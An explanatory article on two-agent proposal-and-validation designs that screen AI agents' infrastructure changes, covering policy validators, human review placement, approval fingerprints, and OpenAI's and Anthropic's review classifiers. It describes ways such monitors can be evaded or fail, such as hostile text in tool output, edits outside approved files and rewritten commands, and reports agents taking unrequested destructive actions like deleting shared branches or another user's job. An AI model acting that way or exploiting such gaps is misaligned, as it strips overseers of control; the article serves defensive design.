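# Two-agent proposal and validation: checking an AI agent's proposed change against policy before human review

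## What is a two-agent proposal and validation design?

Two-agent proposal and validation is a way to control the changes AI agents make to computer systems and the records in them. One agent drafts a change but cannot apply it. A second agent checks the draft against a written policy, and a person reviews some or all of the changes that pass. The change may be a code edit, a configuration setting, a new access permission or an entry in a company's accounts.

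For example, a company's operations agent might receive a ticket because a partner's monitoring service cannot reach one of the company's servers. The firewall, which decides which outside connections get through, blocks the numbered port that the service uses. The agent drafts a rule that opens the port to the partner's address. A second agent receives the draft, the ticket and the company's security policy. The policy requires every opening to name a single outside address and carry an expiry date, and it forbids openings to machines that store customer data. The draft meets all three conditions, so the second agent passes it. An engineer then reads the rule, the ticket and the verdict, and decides whether to approve the rule. She may still refuse for a reason that no policy covers, such as the partner's contract having ended last week.

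### Roles and terms

A language model is a program trained on a large amount of text to continue the text it is given. On its own it only produces text. Macedo (2026), in *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent*, describes an agent as a language model that runs tools in a loop until a stopping condition is met. The model calls a tool, reads the result and chooses its next step. Some tools only look up information, but others delete files or rewrite firewall rules, and those need a check before they run.

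The *proposer* is the agent that drafts a change but is not allowed to put it into effect. It submits a *proposal*, which gives the exact edit or command, its target and the request it serves. The *validator* is the second agent, which judges the proposal against the *policy*, the rules that a change must satisfy, written in ordinary language or as code. A validator may be a language model, a fixed program or both. Its *verdict* is to pass the proposal, reject it with reasons or escalate it to a person. The human reviewer has the authority to approve. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, recommends that a change record distinguish the proposed modification, the checks performed and the version admitted into use. In the firewall case, an engineer could then see at once whether the running rule differs from the one the validator checked.

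*PolicyGuard* (2026) uses a language model as the validator. Each time the working agent is about to call a tool that would change stored data, the system gives the model the pending action, the policy and the conversation so far in a single query. The model marks each requirement as met or not met, then returns PASS or BLOCK. A BLOCK includes a message of one to three sentences for the agent. Neither verdict sends the case to a person, so the validator replaces the human reviewer. In *Agentao* (2026), a permission engine in the software around the model does the checking. It allows a call, denies it or holds it for confirmation, depending on the operating mode, the tool, its arguments and the policy of the host application.

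A validator can make two kinds of error. In an invented example, proposers submit 1,000 proposals in a month, and 20 of them violate the policy. If the validator passes 2 of the 20, its *miss rate* (the share of violating proposals that it passes) is 10 per cent. If it flags 49 of the 980 acceptable proposals, its *false-alarm rate* (the share of acceptable proposals that it flags) is 5 per cent. A single accuracy figure combines both kinds of error, so a validator that passed all 1,000 proposals would be 98 per cent accurate despite a miss rate of 100 per cent.

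The design has no settled name, and the names in use give little indication of who makes the final decision. Waseem, Abbasi and colleagues (2026) call it a "generator–evaluator–human" pattern in *TimeArch*, a system for designing software architecture. Macedo writes of a "maker-checker split". Microsoft's *Agent Factory* also uses "maker-checker", but for a looser arrangement in which agents debate and validate outputs together. Elsewhere, Microsoft describes an "evaluator-optimizer" pattern, in which the two agents work in a repeated loop. Names for the checking part vary too. *Think Before You Act* (2026) proposes a "decision gate" and lists related systems built around guards, guardrails and verifiers.

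### The older practices behind the design

Requiring two parties for one consequential act is much older than language models. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder called this principle separation of privilege: a lock that needs two keys is more robust than one that needs a single key. Their examples were a bank safe-deposit box and a nuclear weapon that fires only when two people both give the correct command. Once the lock is closed, the keys can go to "distinct programs, organizations, or individuals", so that no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open it.

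Separation of duty is the commercial counterpart of that principle and is mainly meant to prevent fraud. David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst and Whinney made it central to their 1987 comparison of military and commercial security policy. Specialists met that October in response to the paper, according to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*. Bertino and colleagues later wrote that no individual should have enough authority within the system to commit a fraud alone. One of their examples is a business trip that needs permission from both the department manager and an accountant. Presumably the manager checks whether the trip is worth making and the accountant checks whether the money is there, and much of the protection comes from that difference.

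Banks call this practice maker-checker approval. One employee, the maker, enters a payment, and another, the checker, releases it. The rule guards against theft and mistyped amounts. Nash and Poland describe a security product, widely used for financial transactions, that enforced separation of duty by machine. In one such scheme, a manager picked officers of the day from two separate groups, and each transaction needed authorisation from an officer in each group. In peer code review, a second programmer reads a change before it joins the shared code, mostly to catch honest mistakes rather than deliberate wrongdoing. The review also spreads knowledge of the code through the team.

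*L3M* (2026), a runtime for agents, applies separation of duty almost literally. No party both writes a piece of code and runs it, and an approval specifies the exact bytes it covers. In one pattern, a builder agent produces a program it cannot run, and a runner agent executes a program it cannot alter. An agent may pass permissions to agents beneath it but may never grant them to itself.

Permissions of that sort work the same way for people and programs, but judgement does not transfer so easily. A bank's checker is a different person from the maker and has a job to lose, so a dishonest maker has to find an accomplice and trust them. A model acting as checker has no such stake. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) observes that when a system follows a model's advice on a change, there is "no consequence if the recommendation is incorrect". The second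 signature therefore loses most of its deterrent effect, and its remaining value depends on which problems the validator can detect.

Two agents may also differ less than two bank employees would, because both agents can run on the same model. In its main experiments, *PolicyGuard* deliberately uses a validator from the same vendor and tier as the working agent, such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 in both roles, so that a stronger checker cannot explain the results. This is sound experimental practice, but a deployment that copied it would risk *correlated error*, in which two checkers fail on the same cases more often than chance would produce. GitLab, which sells software-development tools, similarly warns in its guidance on reviewing agents' work that a reviewing agent that shares the author's assumptions tends to find the same things plausible and miss the same edge cases. GitLab recommends using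 a separate model, or at least a separate session without access to the author's reasoning.

### What falls outside the definition

A two-agent design requires a separate agent to check the proposal, so an agent that criticises its own work does not qualify, however many rounds of criticism it goes through. In methods such as Self-Refine, a model writes a draft, comments on it and revises it. *Think Before You Act* notes that such methods give an agent a chance to revise but do not by themselves check whether a consequential action satisfies a policy before it runs. The same agent both proposes and approves the action. Macedo recommends that where a model has to act as judge, it should be a different model, "never the same agent approving itself".

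Filters on a chatbot's text come closer to this design. *Mitigating the OWASP Top 10 For Large Language Models Applications* (2026) describes a coordinating agent that sends a business agent's answer to a security agent, which validates it against a written security policy. As in the firewall case, there are two agents and a policy, but here the security agent checks text that somebody will read. A person usually has to act on a bad answer before it alters any system, whereas a firewall rule takes effect as soon as it loads. A validator of changes also needs information about the target, because the same rule may be harmless on a test server but violate policy on a machine that holds customer data.

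A validator checks a proposed change before it takes effect, while logs and alarms show what has already happened. Saltzer and Schroeder discussed the second approach as "compromise recording", and allowed that a reliable record of a breach can sometimes replace prevention. For example, a commander who knows that a tactical plan has leaked can draw up another. They were wary of relying on such records in computers, because an intruder who has broken the security may be able to undo the record as well. The method also suits only harm that people can repair or work around, which excludes harm such as the publication of a customer's medical history.

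### Where the person stands

A human reviewer can fit into these systems in three main places, though descriptions often mention a "human in the loop" without specifying which. In *pre-screening*, a person reviews every proposal the validator passes. In *escalation-only review*, a person sees only what the validator flags or cannot decide, and everything else goes ahead. In *audit sampling*, a person checks a random share of the passed changes, often after execution.

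In the invented month from earlier, the validator passed 933 proposals, 2 of which were violations, and flagged 67, of which 18 were violations. Under pre-screening, the engineer reads the 933 passed proposals to find 2 violations. Under escalation-only review, she reads the 67 flagged proposals, more than a quarter of which are violations, but never sees the 2 that the validator missed. If she also audits one in twenty passed proposals, she reads about 47 more, with roughly a one in ten chance that they include at least one missed violation.

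The share of violations that take effect depends on the arrangement as well as on the validator's miss rate. Write *m* for the miss rate and *h* for the share of the validator's misses that the person also lets through. The share of violations that take effect is *m* under escalation-only review and *m* × *h* under pre-screening. Under audit sampling it is still *m* if the check comes after execution, though the company will discover some of the damage later. With a miss rate of 10 per cent, one violation in ten takes effect under escalation-only review, and one in twenty under pre-screening if the engineer catches half of the violations the validator misses. Her ordinary record is a poor guide to *h*, because *h* covers only violations that have already passed one check.

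TimeArch uses pre-screening. Waseem and colleagues describe how a stage of the work advances only when fixed consistency rules pass, someone has dealt with the evaluator's findings and the human architect approves. *A-SAW* (Klatt, Di Grazia and Schneider, 2026), a workflow for architecture documents, uses the same arrangement with a fixed program as the validator. The agent only proposes, an automated check looks for references to components that do not exist, and people sign off every draft. *Agentao* fits escalation-only review when a person gives the confirmation it requires. A company can also mix the arrangements. GitLab advises matching the depth of review to the risk, since an edit to code that controls access needs more scrutiny than an edit to documentation.

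### The case for the design, and the doubt

The main argument for adding a validator is volume. GitLab argues that once agents generate code faster than people can read it, a single human review at the end stops scaling, so fixed checks and reviewing agents have to handle the routine part and leave people to use their judgement where it matters. GitLab has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but practice seems to be moving in the same direction. Macedo examined fifty published recipes for running coding agents with little supervision and recorded the main way each verified its results. Thirty-five relied on deterministic tests or fixed rules, eleven on a model acting as judge and only one on a human checkpoint. He classified the catalogue entries by hand and did not run them, so the count shows which methods designers prefer but not how well they work.

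A separate validator can also catch problems that a single proposer cannot detect. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* describes two agents acting independently on a shared budget. Each agent's spending can look acceptable on its own, yet together they overspend, and neither can prevent this just by being more careful. If both had to submit proposals to a validator that tracks their combined spending, it could reject the one that would exceed the budget.

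The same work sharply criticizes the usual way of filling the role. It says current frameworks gate changes "in ways that they hope will work", by asking a language model whether a change is acceptable and following its answer. It prefers an architecture with a mathematical guarantee. Macedo argues more mildly that a model's verdict is an opinion and that designers should not treat it as a deterministic test.

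A weak validator may be worse than none, because its pass can give false assurance and lead the human reviewer to read less carefully. This tendency to accept an automated judgement with less scrutiny than the case warrants is called *automation bias*. A similar concern came up when Klatt and colleagues interviewed 13 practitioners in a large industrial organisation. Eleven would not accept an agent's work unless a person had checked it first, and one feared that a draft's finished look could tempt people to approve it without proper scrutiny. That remark came from one person and was about a draft's appearance, not a validator's verdict, but a mark reading "complies with policy" could have a similar effect.

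Adding a validator could let more violations through if it makes the human reviewer less careful. Suppose an engineer working alone would miss 20 per cent of violations, and the company adds a validator that checks changes first and misses half of the violations. If she stays as careful as before, and the violations the validator misses are no harder for her to catch than others, 10 per cent get through. But if trusting the validator raises her own miss rate above 40 per cent, more get through than when she worked alone.

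## How does a proposed change get from the first agent to execution?

A full pipeline has six stages. The proposer submits a record of the change, and trusted software adds the current state of the system it would affect. The validator returns a verdict, and a router sends the case back to the proposer, to a person, or on to the next stage. A separate program, the *executor*, applies the approved change, and a log links the records of every stage. *Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (He and Yu, 2026) describes nearly the same path, and its worked example is also a firewall rule. OpenAI and Anthropic have deployed shorter versions, in which an approved action runs in the agent's own session.

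Suppose the operations agent's first draft in the earlier firewall example opens the port to every address on the internet, with no expiry date. The partner's monitoring service would work again, but anyone else could connect too.

### The proposal

The agent has no credentials for changing the firewall, so it can only submit a proposal. The table shows its first draft beside the narrower one it submits later.

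| Field | First draft | Second draft |
|---|---|---|
| Outside address | any | 203.0.113.40 |
| Target | port 9443 on server web-07 | port 9443 on server web-07 |
| Expiry | none | 31 December |
| Request it serves | the partner's ticket | the partner's ticket |
| How to undo it | delete the rule | delete the rule |

An agent that misreads the ticket can therefore write a bad proposal but cannot open the port. If the agent had its own firewall credentials, it could skip the remaining stages, and the validator would check only the changes that the agent chose to submit. *OpenKedge* (He and Yu, 2026), which describes a protocol that their later designs build on, counts broad, long-lived credentials among the basic faults of current agent systems because they let a change go beyond its intended scope.

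Software then fixes the record's contents by computing a *fingerprint* (also called a digest or hash), a short string calculated from the record's exact bytes. Changing a single character produces a different fingerprint. Later verdicts and approvals include the fingerprint, so nobody can use an approval of the second draft to apply the first. Without a fixed record, the validator might judge a summary such as "open the monitoring port for the partner", which describes both drafts.

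### The current state of the system

The company's policy forbids openings to machines that store customer data, but neither draft shows what web-07 stores. The agent may have looked this up an hour ago or guessed it from the server's name. Trusted software therefore independently fetches the firewall's existing rules, the server's entry in the company's inventory and the ticket's status. If the proposer supplied those facts, the validator would inherit the proposer's mistakes. OpenKedge, by He and Yu, describes an agent that deletes an "unused" database without knowing that another workload depends on it. A validator that relied on the agent's notes would probably pass that deletion.

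Independent facts can still be wrong. For example, if nobody has recorded that web-07 holds customer data, the proposal passes. The Sovereign Assurance Boundary refuses a proposal if its measurements are out of date or its incident ticket is missing. But He and Yu accept that an attacker who controls an authorised data source could supply false readings with a valid signature.

### The verdict and the route

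The validator rejects the first draft because the rule is not limited to one outside address and has no expiry date. An ordinary permission system would have allowed it, since such systems check who may change the firewall but not whether a particular change makes sense. He and Yu (2026) start from the same failure in *Semantic Quorum Assurance*, where an agent trying to fix a database timeout opens the database to the whole internet, using valid syntax and a role that permits the change. They argue that fixed policy checks cannot recognise the mistake because they lack the context of the incident. That seems too strong for this case, since a one-line policy against opening access to all addresses would catch it. A language model is more useful when the firewall rule looks ordinary and only the ticket shows that it is wrong.

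The router is a plain program that acts on the validator's verdict. It returns the first draft to the agent with the validator's reasons, and the agent submits the second draft, which names the partner's address and expires at the end of the year. The validator passes it, and the router sends it to an engineer because it changes the firewall. Without a router, the company would have to send an engineer either every change, including restarts of minor services, or none, including firewall rules.

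In the Sovereign Assurance Boundary, a proposed change's route to execution depends on its risk score. The score rises with the number of resources affected, the extra privileges involved, the sensitivity of the data, the difficulty of undoing the change and the uncertainty of the evidence. Restarting a service that keeps no data needs only a fixed policy check, while rolling back a release needs a panel of validators. A firewall change needs both the panel and signatures from human operators, and no agent may delete audit logs. Automated checks therefore screen firewall changes before human review, but replace that review for many smaller changes.

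The score can be wrong, for example when a harmless-looking server supports something important that nobody has documented. In He and Yu's tests of a prototype, the chosen route matched expert labels in 96.8 per cent of cases, and the system sent people 68.2 per cent fewer actions than a queue in which they approved everything. The agreement figure does not separate routes that were too strict from routes that were too lax, although only a lax route lets a dangerous change bypass the engineer.

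The engineer reads the second draft together with the facts and the verdict, then signs the fingerprints of both the record and the facts. A chat message saying "looks good" would leave it unclear which draft she meant.

### Execution and the log

Only the executor can change the firewall. It checks that the signatures are genuine and belong to this record, but does not evaluate the rule itself. It then obtains a single-use credential that permits only adding this rule to this firewall. OpenKedge uses short-lived identities for this, each limited to the approved action, resource and period. If the executor had a long-lived administrator credential instead, a bug in the program could open other ports, and anyone who stole the credential could keep using it. If the agent applied the change itself after approval, it could run something other than the rule the engineer had read.

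The executor in the Sovereign Assurance Boundary also refuses to act if the approval has expired or been revoked, or if the policy has changed since the approval was given. When it cannot find out whether an approval still stands, for example because the network is down, it refuses all but the lower-risk changes. An outage can therefore block an urgent repair. For emergencies, He and Yu propose narrower, shorter-lived approvals and a compulsory check afterwards, rather than letting operators bypass the system.

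The log stores the proposal, the facts, the verdict, the engineer's signature and the outcome, all linked by fingerprints. Without those links, the company could see that a rule appeared at 14:05 but not which ticket it served or which draft the engineer had signed. It would also struggle to find every change that the validator had passed under a policy that later proved faulty. The Sovereign Assurance Boundary has a tool that rechecks recent approvals under the updated policy. By then the changes have taken effect, so the tool can only show which ones need undoing.

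### Why the validator cannot execute

The validator does not apply the changes it passes. A validator built on a language model has to read text that other people and programs wrote, including the proposal, the ticket and system logs, and some of that text could lead it to pass a change it should reject. If it also had the firewall credentials, one such error would be enough to open the port. A validator with write access might also correct a flawed draft and apply the new version without anyone checking it.

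Semantic Quorum Assurance (He and Yu) enforces the separation with technical barriers. Each validator on a panel runs in a sealed container with read-only files, no network connection and no write credentials. Trusted software copies the relevant system state into the container beforehand. The validator reaches its language model through a local relay, which removes keys and internal addresses from the outgoing text. Each signed vote includes the fingerprints of the proposal and the evidence, and a number that identifies the current state of the system. The container shuts down after the vote, and a separate gate verifies the votes and makes the change.

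He and Yu argue that these barriers stop any change from reaching the infrastructure without valid votes, provided that the gate and its keys are secure and the infrastructure accepts changes from nowhere else. They do not claim that an approved change is safe, and a change approved by mistake still goes through with valid signatures. It may also be hard to ensure that every change passes through the gate. He and Yu want an emergency path for times when the validators are unavailable, and a forgotten administrator account would be another way to bypass the gate.

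He and Yu built and tested prototypes of both designs, but neither test used live changes. They tested Semantic Quorum Assurance on 500 scenarios generated from templates. They report that unsafe approvals fell from 18.5 per cent when the proposer reviewed its own change to 0.3 per cent when a panel reviewed it. Neither figure measures review by a single separate validator.

He and Yu tested the Sovereign Assurance Boundary by running 500 proposals five times each on one workstation, with simulated cloud services. The fixed policy check took about 2 milliseconds and the executor's checks of signatures and revocations took 0.15 milliseconds, so the steps around the validators add almost no delay. The panel of three validators had a median time of 185 milliseconds. Panels of two took 1.45 seconds in the Semantic Quorum Assurance tests, but the two prototypes were probably not running comparable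 models. He and Yu also list weaker variants of their design, such as one without revocation checks, but give measurements only for the full version, so their results show that the stages can work together but not how much protection each one adds.

### When something changes after approval

The engineer might approve the second draft in the afternoon, and the executor might apply it the next morning. If a colleague moves customer data to web-07 overnight, the rule will violate the policy even though the proposal hasn't changed and its fingerprint still matches. Security engineers call this a *time of check to time of use* problem.

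A *drift check* detects changes in the system since the verdict. Just before acting, the executor fetches the facts behind the verdict again and refuses to proceed if they differ by more than a set limit. Someone has to choose which facts to compare, because comparing the entire system would let almost any activity cancel the approval, while comparing only the firewall's settings would miss the customer data.

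Semantic Quorum Assurance uses a stricter test. A counter goes up with every change to the system, and votes are valid only until the counter next changes. If validators assess two proposals at the same time, the first to take effect cancels the other's approval, even if the two are unrelated. To reduce unnecessary cancellations, He and Yu keep separate counters for separate groups of resources.

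A fingerprint check detects changes to the proposal itself, but it covers only the bytes used to compute the fingerprint. Many companies manage their infrastructure through text files in a *repository*, a store that holds a project's files and their history. The approved file may contain little more than an instruction to apply the settings in a folder, while the firewall rules are in other files. In *When the Approved File Is Unchanged* (October 2026), Hossen calls all the repository files that a run is configured to read the run's *authority set*. An approval has *authority-set integrity* if it fixes the contents of every file in that set.

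Hossen picked 20 public repositories in which an approved file leads to others, and traced by hand which files would decide the result of a run. These *authority sets* ranged from 2 to 44 files. Of the 5,251 *commits* (recorded changes to a repository) that Hossen examined, 542 altered at least one file in the authority set. In 296 of those, or 54.6 per cent, the approved file stayed the same, so a system that compared only that file's fingerprint would not have detected the change.

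These were ordinary edits by developers, and the count includes harmless ones such as a corrected comment, so it does not show how often an approver would have changed her mind. One repository accounts for 130 of the 296 edits, and without it the share falls to 43.6 per cent. Still, the gap can be serious. In a local copy of one public repository, Hossen changed one line in a settings file, which lowered the number of human approvals needed for high-risk changes from one to zero. The approved policy file stayed the same, and a check on that file alone accepted the result.

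For a one-off change, the simplest remedy is to approve a whole commit and run exactly that version. This fixes every file, so any later edit, even to the documentation, requires a new approval. That would suit the firewall rule, but not a standing approval, such as permission to run a deployment command for the next month, because the repository will keep changing. A compromise is to fix only the authority set, which would have required a new approval for about one commit in ten in Hossen's sample.

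Someone still has to list the files that an approval record covers. Hossen asked two coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, to produce these records, which covered all the relevant files in 59 of 62 runs. But 16 runs on one deployment task produced five different sets of files, and in two of those runs the agent left out all 42 files that described the infrastructure. The agents computed nearly all the fingerprints correctly, so a correct fingerprint doesn't show that the list is complete.

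The listing was hard for people too, since the hand audit changed 12 of the first 30 candidate lists and excluded another 10. Hossen recommends that the checking software compute the fingerprint itself and take the list from a source it can verify, such as a saved plan from Terraform, a tool that creates cloud resources from text files. The saved plan contains the settings it was made from, and Terraform can later carry it out exactly.

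### OpenAI's Codex Auto-review

Auto-review and its counterpart in Claude Code mostly replace human approval of individual actions. Both resemble escalation-only review, except that a rejected action normally goes back to the agent first and reaches a person only if the agent cannot find another way.

By default, Codex works in a *sandbox*, a restricted area where it can read files, edit a chosen folder and run local commands, but has no network access. In manual mode, the user must approve each action that goes beyond those limits. With Auto-review, a second Codex agent decides whether to approve it. OpenAI's documentation, *Auto-review*, calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox's limits stay the same.

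The reviewer handles commands that need to run outside the sandbox, blocked network connections, edits outside the permitted folders and visits to new websites. Actions the sandbox already allows skip review. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The other 720 would have interrupted someone in manual mode, but went to the reviewer instead, which approved 713. After the 7 denials, the agent continued by a safer route in 4 cases and stopped to ask the user in 3.

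The validator therefore checked about one action in fourteen, so the sandbox settings matter at least as much as the validator's judgement. Users can also write exceptions that let certain commands run outside the sandbox without review. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizeable minority of users inside OpenAI had made an exception for every command beginning with "python", which covers almost anything a program can do.

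The reviewer receives a shortened transcript and the exact request, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can run read-only checks, though OpenAI says it rarely does. It returns a decision with reasons. After a denial, the agent must find a materially safer alternative or stop and ask the user. Repeated denials end the agent's turn.

The user can overrule a denial for one retry of that exact action. But the retry goes through the reviewer again, and the reviewer may refuse it if the policy does not let users override that class of denial. The validator can therefore block an action the user has approved, whereas in the firewall example the engineer could refuse a change the validator had passed. The agent's requests for permission to operate an application on the user's computer still go straight to the user.

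The firewall change would need network access, so it would go to the reviewing agent unless an exception covered it. If that agent approved the change, the port would open without a person having read the rule.

### Anthropic's Claude Code auto mode

Claude Code's auto mode sends actions to a classifier, a language model that allows or blocks them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the classifier as "a substitute for a human approver". Tools that only read or search skip it, as do edits inside the project folder, which the user can inspect and reverse later. The classifier checks most other actions, including shell commands, web requests and file operations outside the project. It also checks tasks that the agent hands to a helper agent, because the helper would otherwise treat the agent's instructions as if they came from the user.

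In the original design, the check has two steps. The first is a fast yes-or-no decision that errs towards blocking. Only the actions it flags go on to the second step, a slower assessment with written reasoning. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. This protects the classifier from misleading text but also leaves it without facts about the system. Anthropic accepts, for example, that the classifier may be unable to tell whether the agent looked up a job's name or made it up.

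Anthropic has since added software that supplies some of the missing facts. According to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the system now checks whether code is being uploaded to a public or private destination, and flags unsaved work to the classifier before a command that could discard it. These checks do part of the job that the full pipeline gives to trusted software.

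When an action is blocked, the agent receives a reason and tries another approach. If its actions are blocked repeatedly, Claude Code returns to asking the user, or ends the process when it is running unattended. Claude Code also blocks the action when the classifier produces no usable verdict, according to Anthropic's current documentation. Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August 2026, so the classifier is now the usual reviewer for many users.

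A company can require human review earlier by writing a rule that always prompts a person before certain commands run. Claude Code applies these rules before it consults the classifier, but they match a command's text, so they can miss the same action written differently. Hossen notes that standing approvals in both Codex and Claude Code also match the command's text and are not tied to the contents of any file. A rule that allows a deployment script therefore still applies after someone edits the script, and the validator never receives the command. Claude Code has a setting that suspends rules allowing commands and sends nearly all shell commands to the classifier, which adds some delay.

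For the firewall, the company could list its network settings as protected infrastructure. The classifier would then check that the user had named the specific change, so "fix the partner's connection" would probably not be enough, but a request to open port 9443 on web-07 to the partner's address might be. If it is, the user authorises the change through her wording before the agent writes the command, and she may never read the command. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

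## What does the validator check a change against?

A policy written as code can lead to a different verdict on a change than the same policy written as prose. Suppose the policy contains the rule "no database may be reachable from the public internet".

### One rule in code and in prose

A *policy engine* is a program that tests a recorded request against rules written as code. NVIDIA uses one called Open Policy Agent in OpenShell, its software for running AI agents under restrictions. When an agent tries to contact an outside service, the engine can check the destination, the port, the program making the connection and the details of the request before anything is sent.

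For the database rule, an engine could reject every proposal that makes this line true:

```
target.kind == "database" && source.address == "any"
```

The double equals sign tests whether two values match, and "&&" means "and". The line is written in the Common Expression Language, which Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) uses for its example policies. The engine needs only the kind of machine and the outside address to evaluate the line. The address is in the proposal, and trusted software can look up the kind of machine in the company's inventory. The engine always returns the same verdict for the same two facts.

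A language model receives the rule as an English sentence, together with the proposal, the ticket and any facts the software has collected. It can apply the rule to an arrangement that no programmer foresaw, but it may also interpret the rule differently from one day to the next. The invented proposals below show where the two validators would disagree. Nobody has run this test, so the last column gives the results one might expect from a competent model.

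| Proposal | Verdict from the code | Likely verdict from a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Open the database server db-03 to any address | Reject | Reject |
| Open db-03 to one partner's address | Pass | Either, depending on how it reads "public internet" |
| Open web-07, which forwards database connections to db-03, to any address | Pass | Reject, if it has been told about the forwarding |
| Open web-07, which holds a database missing from the inventory, to any address | Pass | Pass, unless the ticket mentions the database |

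A strict reader would reject the second proposal because the partner connects over the public internet, while a lenient reader would accept it because one named address is not the public. The code applies the lenient reading, since it compares the address with "any", though whoever wrote it may not have noticed that the policy can be read both ways.

The code fails on the third proposal only because the line checks a single machine. An engineer could give the engine a map of the company's network and have it follow every forwarding rule. On a network with thousands of rules, a program would probably do that more reliably than a language model. In the fourth case, neither validator has the fact it needs, so reading the policy better would not help.

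### What a comparison of fields cannot settle

Suppose the policy also requires every opening to expire within a year and to be no wider than the ticket needs. The engine can check the expiry date by comparing two dates in the record. But the record has no field for how wide the opening needs to be, so someone has to read the partner's complaint and understand that a monitoring service needs one port on one server.

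If the company added a field called "access matches the ticket" and had the engine require a "yes", the engine would check only that the field contained "yes". Whoever filled in the field would judge whether the access matched the ticket, and if that were the proposer, it would be approving its own work.

Intent raises the same difficulty. In one incident Anthropic describes, a user told an agent to "cancel my job". The agent searched a shared computing cluster, chose the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The command would have been identical if the user had named that job, so only the conversation shows that the user hadn't.

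Anthropic also tried a version of its classifier that saw the agent's actions without the user's messages. That version let through the smallest share of dangerous actions, but it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. Without the request, even a language model could not recognise permission, and neither can a fixed rule that only compares fields of the command.

Fixed rules have the compensating strength that other people can check their results. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, argue that a policy must always return the same output for the same input. Otherwise the same sequence of actions could be allowed on one run and blocked on the next, and an auditor could not reproduce the decision from the log. They still let a language model give an opinion, which is recorded as another step that a fixed rule can take into account. An auditor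 could confirm that the rule treated the opinion correctly, but not that the opinion was right.

### Which checker should have the final word?

AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* advises against relying on a language model as the authority on a request's risk if the model is exposed to the same untrusted content as the request. Hostile text in that content could lead the model to mark a dangerous request as low-risk. The model may offer a classification, but a layer of fixed logic has to check it and make the final decision.

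AWS recommends a baseline in which operations that only read data go ahead unreviewed, one person approves each low-risk change, and payments, deletions and messages to outsiders need stricter approval. If one of these riskier actions were labeled as low-risk or read-only, it would get less human review than the company intended.

The argument is persuasive for risk, because most of what determines risk is already on record: the kind of operation, the resource, the time of day, and how often the agent has made such requests. It is weaker for intent, where fixed logic has nothing to compare.

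The objection applies only partly to Anthropic's classifier, which replaces the human approver for most actions, because the classifier does not receive the output of the agent's tools. But the agent reads that output and writes the commands that the classifier judges, so hostile text in the output can still influence the verdict indirectly.

A validator can use both kinds of checker. In the safest combination, a rejection by the fixed rules is final, and the model examines only the proposals that pass them, which it can then reject or escalate. A violation gets through only if both checkers pass it, so the combined miss rate is never higher than the lower of their separate miss rates. However, the combination produces more false alarms. If the rules flag 2 per cent of acceptable proposals and the model alone would flag 5 per cent, together they flag between 5 and 7 per cent.

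Claude Code's fixed rules, by contrast, can also allow a command without sending it to the model. When a user turns on auto mode, Anthropic therefore suspends allow rules that it knows would permit almost anything, such as unrestricted access to the command line. Anthropic acknowledges that any list of such rules will be incomplete.

OpenClaw's *Safer Than YOLO* announces an optional mode for an agent that runs commands on its user's machine. This mode also applies fixed policy first. Low-risk requests that the policy does not settle go to a further review, and people stay involved. In any design of this kind, it matters whether the second checker can loosen the first one's decision or only tighten it.

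### Anthropic's decision criteria

Anthropic has published an unusually full account of what its classifier checks. The classifier's instructions are a fixed template with three parts that customers can edit: the trust boundary, the block rules and the exceptions. The fixed part gives instructions for working out what an action would do and whether the user authorised it.

The classifier has to judge an action by its real effect. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier evaluates the contents of the script. It treats a chain of commands as one action. It then checks the block rules first, then the exceptions, and finally the user's authorisation.

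There are more than twenty block rules by default, which Anthropic sorts into four groups:

- destroying data or sending it outside, for example by deleting cloud storage in bulk
- weakening security, for example by switching off logging
- crossing trust boundaries, for example by running code from an outside source or searching for usable credentials
- bypassing review or affecting other people, for example by releasing software to production or changing a shared resource

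Several of these depend on what counts as outside. By default, the classifier trusts only the repository the agent is working in. A company that keeps backups in its own cloud storage has to name that storage as trusted, or the classifier may treat an ordinary backup as a leak. No general-purpose model could make this judgement unaided, because a storage address may not show who owns the storage.

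The exceptions are narrow by default and cover harmless actions that match a block rule. For instance, the agent may install software packages that the project already lists and upload its work to the *branch* (a separate line of development) assigned to the session.

The test of authorisation is stricter than whether an action would help with the user's task. In Anthropic's example, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete those that matched a pattern. The deletion was irreversible, and the user might have meant only the copies on her own machine. The classifier blocks the command under the published criteria. It treats anything the agent decides for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and it treats "can we fix this?" as a question, not an instruction.

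The classifier also goes wrong most often on this test. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the action as dangerous but accepted weak evidence of consent. For example, a user had said "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or set of code edits awaiting review), and the classifier treated that as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions but found no version that gained more than it lost. Adding block rules would not prevent these misses, because the existing rules had already matched the actions.

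A user's permission also has limits. An engineer might authorise a change by explicitly asking for db-03 to be opened to everyone, but the company's policy would still forbid it. A prohibition that applies no matter who is asking should be a fixed rule, so that no interpretation of the conversation can weaken it.

### Proving what a policy permits

Sometimes the proposed change is to the policy itself. OpenShell blocks network requests that its policy does not allow, and an optional feature lets the blocked agent ask for a new rule. NVIDIA's *Use Policy Advisor* gives the example of an agent that needs to update a project's documentation on GitHub. The draft rule would allow one program to make one kind of request, and only to the project's documentation folder.

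A developer working outside the restricted environment then approves or rejects each draft. If the rule is too broad, the developer can send it back with a reason such as "Scope this to docs/ paths only." NVIDIA tells reviewers to judge the structured rule and treats the agent's explanation as supporting context. For example, a convincing explanation of why the documentation needs updating would not justify a rule that allows access to the whole project.

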